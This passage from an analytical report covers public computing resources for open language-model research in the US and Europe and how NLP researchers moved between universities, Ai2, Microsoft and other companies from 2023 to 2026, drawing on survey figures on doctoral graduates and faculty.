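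That part came to about 3.3 million hours on single GPUs or whole servers, or 3.2 × 10²⁴ operations. All the AI projects together had about half as much computing as the Swiss developers used to pretrain Apertus. The real amount was probably smaller, because CSET's total implies that the chips ran near their theoretical maximum speed, and training rarely reaches much more than half of that.

The NAIRR Pilot had received more than 600 requests and approved 350 projects by about March 2025, according to its slides. If those projects had shared the 3.3 million hours equally, each would have had one GPU or server for about a year. That is enough for fine-tuning, analysis and small-scale pretraining, and it would help a group that otherwise has a few older cards.

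NSF has since added capacity. ACCESS, the programme that allocates time on NSF's machines, reports in *Investing in the Future of Research* that two systems at the University of Illinois, Delta and DeltaAI, now give NAIRR projects the equivalent of 2.6 million A100 hours a year. At 40% of the chips' theoretical speed, that is about 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations, enough for all the projects together to train the 32-billion-parameter model once a year. The cloud company Voltage Park pledged a million H100 hours, enough for one more such run, according to its *5 Ways the NAIRR Pilot is Expanding Access to AI Research Resources* (2025).

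Some projects use this capacity to help many others. According to NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years*, the National Deep Inference Fabric at Northeastern University will let researchers across the country examine the internal calculations of large language models on a shared system. Groups that could never load such a model on their own machines can then run probing experiments on it.

In September 2026 NSF awarded $35 million over five years for a centre to run NAIRR permanently. NSF says the centre will coordinate the machines, run a common website and train users. The money will not buy chips, because the call for proposals, as listed in GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, excludes buying infrastructure. The resource's capacity will still depend on other federal budgets and company donations.

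However, better management can make existing chips more useful. *The National Research Platform* (2025) describes a separate network of more than 1,400 GPUs that American universities share. Average use of the GPUs rose from 21% to 31% after the organisers introduced reservations for the A100s. Chips can sit idle despite long queues when the free ones are too old or too scattered for the waiting jobs.

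### European and British machines and the Ai2 project

Europe has put more of its public AI computing into single large machines. The table shows how long three of them would take to train the 32-billion-parameter model if all their chips ran the job at the H100 speed used above.

| Machine | Location | Nvidia GH200 chips | Time for the whole machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI | Bristol, United Kingdom | 5,448 | 6 days |
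| Alps | Lugano, Switzerland | About 10,700 | 3 days |
| JUPITER | Jülich, Germany | About 24,000 | 1.4 days |

Language projects share public supercomputers with climate scientists, physicists and others, so none gets a whole machine for long. But a single project can use thousands of connected chips, which a large pretraining run requires. Apertus, trained on Alps, is the clearest example of such a run on a public machine.

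Smaller shares have also produced usable models. A group of European universities and companies trained EuroLLM-9B on about 4 trillion tokens in 35 languages, using 400 of the H100s in MareNostrum 5 in Barcelona. Training took 2.2 × 10²³ operations by the six-operations rule, or 70% of the figure for GPT-3. Isambard-AI, which cost the British government £225 million, did not open fully until July 2025. The EU's planned "gigafactories", with about 100,000 chips each, should not count as capacity until researchers can use them.

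The United States has made one concentrated investment in open language models. In August 2025 NSF and Nvidia announced $152 million over five years for a project led by Ai2 to build fully open models for scientific research. NSF provides $75 million and Nvidia $77 million. The project's partners include the University of Washington and three other universities. Noah Smith, who leads the project, works at both Ai2 and the University of Washington.

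If Ai2 spent the whole sum on H100s at $2.50 an hour, it would get about 61 million chip-hours. That would cover 76 training runs of the 32-billion-parameter model, or one run on the scale of GPT-5, which would use about three quarters of the project's five-year budget. The money must also pay for staff, data and failed experiments, but it can still support a steady series of models of OLMo's size.

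## 2023 to 2026: where NLP researchers go

The grant from NSF and Nvidia can pay for chips, but training a large model also takes people who have done it before. In March 2026, seven months after NSF and Nvidia announced the grant, Microsoft began hiring Ai2's most experienced model builders.

### The departures from Ai2

On 12 March Ai2 told its staff of about 200 that Ali Farhadi, chief executive since July 2023, was leaving. Later that month GeekWire, a technology news site, reported that Microsoft was hiring Farhadi and his colleagues Hanna Hajishirzi, Ranjay Krishna and Sophie Lebrecht. Hajishirzi, an NLP researcher, had co-led OLMo and was one of the lead investigators on the NSF and Nvidia project. Krishna had led Ai2's Molmo models, which handle images as well as text, and Lebrecht had been chief operating officer. Farhadi, Hajishirzi and Krishna kept their professorships at the University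 of Washington.

By May, at least ten former Ai2 staff had joined Microsoft, including what GeekWire calls the core of the OLMo effort. Luca Soldaini, Kyle Lo and Dirk Groeneveld were among them. They work in a team that builds Microsoft's own models so that the company depends less on OpenAI. Ai2 spoke of "a small number of departures". Ten people are about 5% of its staff, but they included much of the team behind OLMo, its best-known language model.

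Farhadi wrote that he wanted to see what becomes possible when people build AI "from within a frontier ecosystem". Ai2's board chair, Bill Hilf, told GeekWire that Farhadi wanted to work at the largest scale, and that it is "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit". The board had to consider whether trying to keep up with companies was the best use of charitable money.

Unnamed people told GeekWire that funding also played a part. Ai2's main backer, the $3.1 billion Fund for Science and Technology, was replacing a general annual budget with grants for specific proposals. The same people expected the fund to favour applications over open language models. The fund replied that Ai2's mission was unchanged and that the fund's own strategy was still under development. None of these accounts mentions pay, which may also have mattered.

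Nathan Lambert, who worked on OLMo's later training, also left, but not for Microsoft. In *Farewell Ai2*, published on Interconnects, he says he came very close to taking a company job and doesn't blame those who did. He complains that scientists who want to do this work for the public cannot easily find support.

Ai2 has continued to release fully open work. In October 2026 it presented two language models, Olmo Hybrid and Bolmo, at a conference, though conference papers often describe work from many months earlier. On 30 November it began a week of releases that included tools for training models. The next day it published a research agent with 4 billion parameters, which it describes in *Introducing DR Tulu 2*.

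Ai2's emphasis may be changing. The headlines in its *Newsletter archive* from April to November mention robots, web agents and climate models, but no new OLMo model. That fits the fund's reported preference for applications. The lack of a new model is weak evidence that the series has stopped, because a year also passed between OLMo 2 and OLMo 3.

### Professors with two employers

According to a biography from Ai2, Farhadi has been a professor at the University of Washington since 2012. During that time Farhadi also worked at Ai2, co-founded a start-up that Apple bought, led machine learning work at Apple and returned to run Ai2.

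Hajishirzi's move shows how much the result depends on the rule. Suppose Hajishirzi writes one solo paper before the move and another after it, and both list the university first and the other employer second.

| Rule for classification | With Ai2 as the other employer | With Microsoft as the other employer |
|---|---|---|
| First-listed employer | University | University |
| Any large listed technology firm | No company author | Company author |
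| Both a university and a company on the paper | Academic | University–company collaboration |
| Highest-paying employer | Industry, if Ai2 pays more | Industry, if Microsoft pays more |

The payroll study by Akcigit and colleagues classifies researchers by their highest-paying employer and treats Ai2 as industry, so it may count Hajishirzi as having been in industry all along. A survey of university departments would not record a departure either, because the university still employs all three professors. Neither source would show that the professors now have access to a company's computing power and that a company has a say over what they publish.

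### New doctoral graduates

New PhDs are the largest group moving from universities to companies. The usual source of data on them is the Taulbee Survey, in which the Computing Research Association (CRA) asks departments in the United States and Canada about their students and staff. The survey has a category for AI but none for NLP.

Zhao and colleagues quote a well-known result from Stanford's AI Index. The share of new AI PhDs going to industry rose from 40.9% in 2011 to 70.7% in 2022, while the share going to academia fell from 41.6% to 20.0%. Stanford HAI's newest figures run to 2024. The table leaves out people who were self-employed, unemployed or in the survey's "other" group.

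| Year | Industry | Academia | Government | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 280 (77%) | 79 (22%) | 3 (1%) | 362 |
| 2023 | 278 (72%) | 103 (27%) | 7 (2%) | 388 |
| 2024 | 288 (65%) | 145 (33%) | 9 (2%) | 442 |

Companies hired eight more graduates in 2024 than in 2022, but industry's share fell by 12 percentage points because the total grew by 80. Stanford HAI writes in its summary that the share going to industry "has stayed flat", but only the number of graduates did. It also attributes all of the growth to academia, which took 66 of the 80 additional graduates. With the omitted groups included, industry's share in 2024 was 62.75%, which should be compared with the 70.7% for 2022.

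A change in which departments answer the survey could also change these shares. According to the Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025*, 182 of 297 departments and schools responded in 2022 (61%) and 157 of 314 in 2024 (50%). If departments that send most of their graduates to companies stopped answering, industry's share would fall even if graduates made the same choices. The response rate recovered to 62% in 2025 only because the association invited fewer departments, and the number of responses fell again, to 141.

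The Computing Research Association's *Doctoral Programs* now follows 63 departments that reported every year from 2020 to 2025, so that changes in respondents don't distort the trend. Among their graduates in all areas of computing, industry's share was 63.1% in 2022, 54.8% in 2024 and 61.4% in 2025. Changing respondents therefore don't fully explain the dip, which had largely disappeared by 2025. If AI graduates followed the same pattern, their 65% industry share in 2024 was a temporary low.

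Departments also lose track of many graduates. Of the 2,093 people who earned US computing doctorates in the 2025 survey, 935 went to industry, 488 went to academia, 92 went elsewhere or were unemployed, and the destinations of 578 were unknown. Industry's share of the known cases is 61.7%. Its share of all graduates could be from 45%, if none of the 578 joined a company, to 72%, if all of them did. The federal survey of people receiving doctorates is a better source for totals. The National Academies' *Pathways to Doctoral Degrees in Computing* (2025) reports that its response rate is above 90%, compared with an average of 73% for American departments in the Taulbee Survey.

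The definition of an AI doctorate matters even more. Fortune (2025) reports 4,854 "AI-relevant" PhDs in mathematics and computer science in 2022, and says that 70% of such graduates took private-sector jobs in 2023. That share closely matches the Taulbee result, but Taulbee covers only about 400 people who specialised in AI, and the 70% may not hold for the thousands of other graduates.

A first job can also be a poor guide to a career. Omar Khattab, who developed widely used software for language models as a doctoral student at Stanford, worked at Databricks before starting as an assistant professor at MIT in 2025. A survey of first jobs would place him in industry. It would also count a graduate as an academic if they joined Google after a two-year research post at a university.

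### From one company to another

Much of the news about AI researchers changing jobs is about moves between companies. Noam Shazeer, one of the Transformer's eight authors, joined Google in 2000 and left in 2021 to co-found the chatbot company Character.AI. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer joins OpenAI after two-year return stint* reports that Google brought Shazeer back in 2024, along with part of the start-up's research team, in a $2.7 billion deal. Shazeer then helped lead work on the Gemini models. In June 2026, Shazeer announced a move to OpenAI, according to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026).

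In June 2025, Meta similarly hired Jiahui Yu, Shuchao Bi, Shengjia Zhao and Hongyu Ren from OpenAI for its new superintelligence group, according to Fortune (2025). Several of Meta's recruits soon left, some for OpenAI.

Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* gives several motives besides salary. Some researchers want shares in Anthropic or OpenAI before those companies go public. Others want more computing power or more influence over what a company builds. Some fear that AI will soon do much of their work and that their skills are therefore worth the most now. A university can offer freedom to choose a research subject, but it cannot match the shares or the computing power.

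Companies also cut research jobs during this period. In October 2025 Meta cut about 600 jobs in its AI division, including some in the laboratory Yann LeCun founded, while it kept hiring for its newest team. High pay for a few people therefore does not show that demand for researchers rose everywhere.

### Company researchers who found start-ups

All eight of the Transformer paper's authors had left Google by the end of 2023. Seven founded or co-founded companies. For example, Aidan Gomez started Cohere with two partners in 2019, and Llion Jones helped start Sakana AI in Tokyo in 2023. The eighth, Łukasz Kaiser, joined OpenAI.

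Start-ups can lose their founders just as quickly. Lilian Weng left OpenAI and co-founded Thinking Machines Lab, then announced in mid-2026 that she was leaving because the role was affecting her health. Days later, the technology publication The Information reported that she was returning to OpenAI. According to Axios, she was the fourth co-founder to leave Thinking Machines Lab within a year.

Researchers can found a company without giving up a university post. LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 to start a company and remained a professor at New York University. Alexander Rush, whose group at Harvard helped build the translation toolkit OpenNMT, later became a professor at Cornell and in 2025 joined Cursor, then a start-up making a coding tool.

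### Returns to universities

Figures on moves back to universities are scarce, and the best ones cover all of computing. The Computing Research Association's *Faculty Growth & Attrition* reports that 55 of the 414 people departments hired in 2025 (13%) came from industry. The total includes teaching staff and postdoctoral researchers.

The association concludes that most of those 55 recruits from industry took posts outside the tenure track, but nearly half may have taken posts that can lead to a permanent professorship. It reports 218 new assistant professors with a known source, about 193 of whom came from other universities, postdoctoral posts or doctoral programmes. The estimate of nearly half assumes that the other 25 or so came from companies.

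Departments reported that 7.5% of their faculty losses were departures to industry, 39% were retirements and 38% were moves to other academic posts. The 7.5% and the 13% have different bases, so they shouldn't be compared directly. For 55 people to have left for companies, the 109 departments would have had to lose about 730 people in total, or nearly seven each, but the median department lost two. Arrivals from companies therefore probably outnumbered full departures to them.

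These figures are hard to reconcile with a large net loss of professors, but they do not show that famous NLP professors are returning. Some arrivals taught programming after a career in software, and the losses exclude professors who split their time with a company.

### Faculty hiring, research funding and visas

Universities still struggled to fill posts. In the same survey, departments tried to hire 388 assistant professors and hired 303. Across all types of post, the most common reason for a vacancy was that candidates had turned down the offer (45 of the 98 reasons given). The survey does not record whether those candidates preferred companies or other universities.

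In a fixed group of 89 computing departments, the number of assistant professors also fell by 6.6% between 2024 and 2025, associate professors by 1.1% and full professors by 5.4%. But Higher Ed Dive reports that American colleges had 7% more tenured and tenure-track staff across all subjects in 2025 than a year earlier. Computing departments expected to have 11.5% more assistant professors the following year, though these plans may change once budgets are settled.

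Departments are also admitting fewer doctoral students. Among those that reported in both years, new admissions fell 12.8%, from 3,419 to 2,982, while doctorates awarded rose 14.4%, according to the Computing Research Association. Most 2025 graduates began their studies several years earlier, so the fall in admissions will not reduce the number of new doctorates until around 2030.

American policy is a plausible cause. In 2025 the government cancelled many research grants, paused interviews for student visas for several weeks and introduced a $100,000 fee for many new H-1B visas, which companies and universities use to hire foreign researchers. NLP depends heavily on people from abroad. Foreign students made up at least 64% of those starting computer science doctorates in 2025.

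Foreign applications for doctoral places in the fixed group rose from 15,469 in 2022 to 29,071 in 2025, so lack of interest does not explain the decline. But many applicants for 2025 would have applied in late 2024, before the new policies, so these numbers cannot show whether the policies put people off. Departments unsure of their grants may have offered fewer places, and some students may not have received visas. The Computing Research Association names immigration problems as a likely cause of falling enrolment in master's courses but gives no such explanation for doctorates.

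### How well "brain drain" describes the moves

The number of graduates in academic jobs is growing. Stanford HAI argues that this challenges the simplest form of the brain drain claim, that companies are emptying universities of AI researchers. The steady output of doctorates also challenges that claim, since departments cannot train more students for long without people to supervise them.

A graduate who joins a company is also not necessarily a loss to universities, since doctoral programmes are partly meant to train people for work outside universities. The 388 posts for assistant professors amounted to about one for every six new computing doctorates in the United States and Canada, so most graduates would have had to work elsewhere even if companies had paid no more than universities.

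The claim is stronger for particular skills. Few groups outside companies have ever trained a model of OLMo's size and published the whole process, so losing ten people from a staff of 200, which would hardly affect most organisations, can matter to one of these groups. Lambert wrote on leaving that published methods for the later stages of training were about as far behind companies' methods as they had ever been. The people best able to close that gap now work mostly for companies.

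Departures can also harm the teaching of students who stay. Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin studied AI professors who left North American universities for companies between 2004 and 2018. Students at the affected universities later founded fewer AI start-ups and raised less money for them. Gofman and Jin think the most likely reason is that these students learned less about AI. They measured only entrepreneurship, so the effect on students who became researchers could be larger or smaller.

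Joint posts may reduce this harm. A professor who keeps a university position can still supervise students, suggest problems that matter in practice and perhaps arrange internships with access to large machines. But the professor has less time for students and may know things the company keeps confidential. No study has yet compared the students of Hajishirzi, Krishna or similar professors before and after such a move.

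People who leave universities publish less on average, but some keep writing papers. In the 2022 survey by Michael and colleagues, 62% of respondents in industry described their jobs as publication-oriented. The survey was open only to recently published authors, so the share among all company researchers must be lower.

Others bring knowledge out of companies. Lambert finished a doctorate at Berkeley in 2022, learned to train models with human feedback at Hugging Face, and joined Ai2 in 2023, where Lambert helped create Tülu 3, a published method for the later stages of training. Lambert credits some of this rapid rise to more senior scientists leaving for companies that publish little, which left room for younger people.

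Graduate students at other universities now build on OLMo, and they can continue because Ai2 published the model's data and code before the team broke up. Microsoft will decide whether the students can use what the same researchers develop next.
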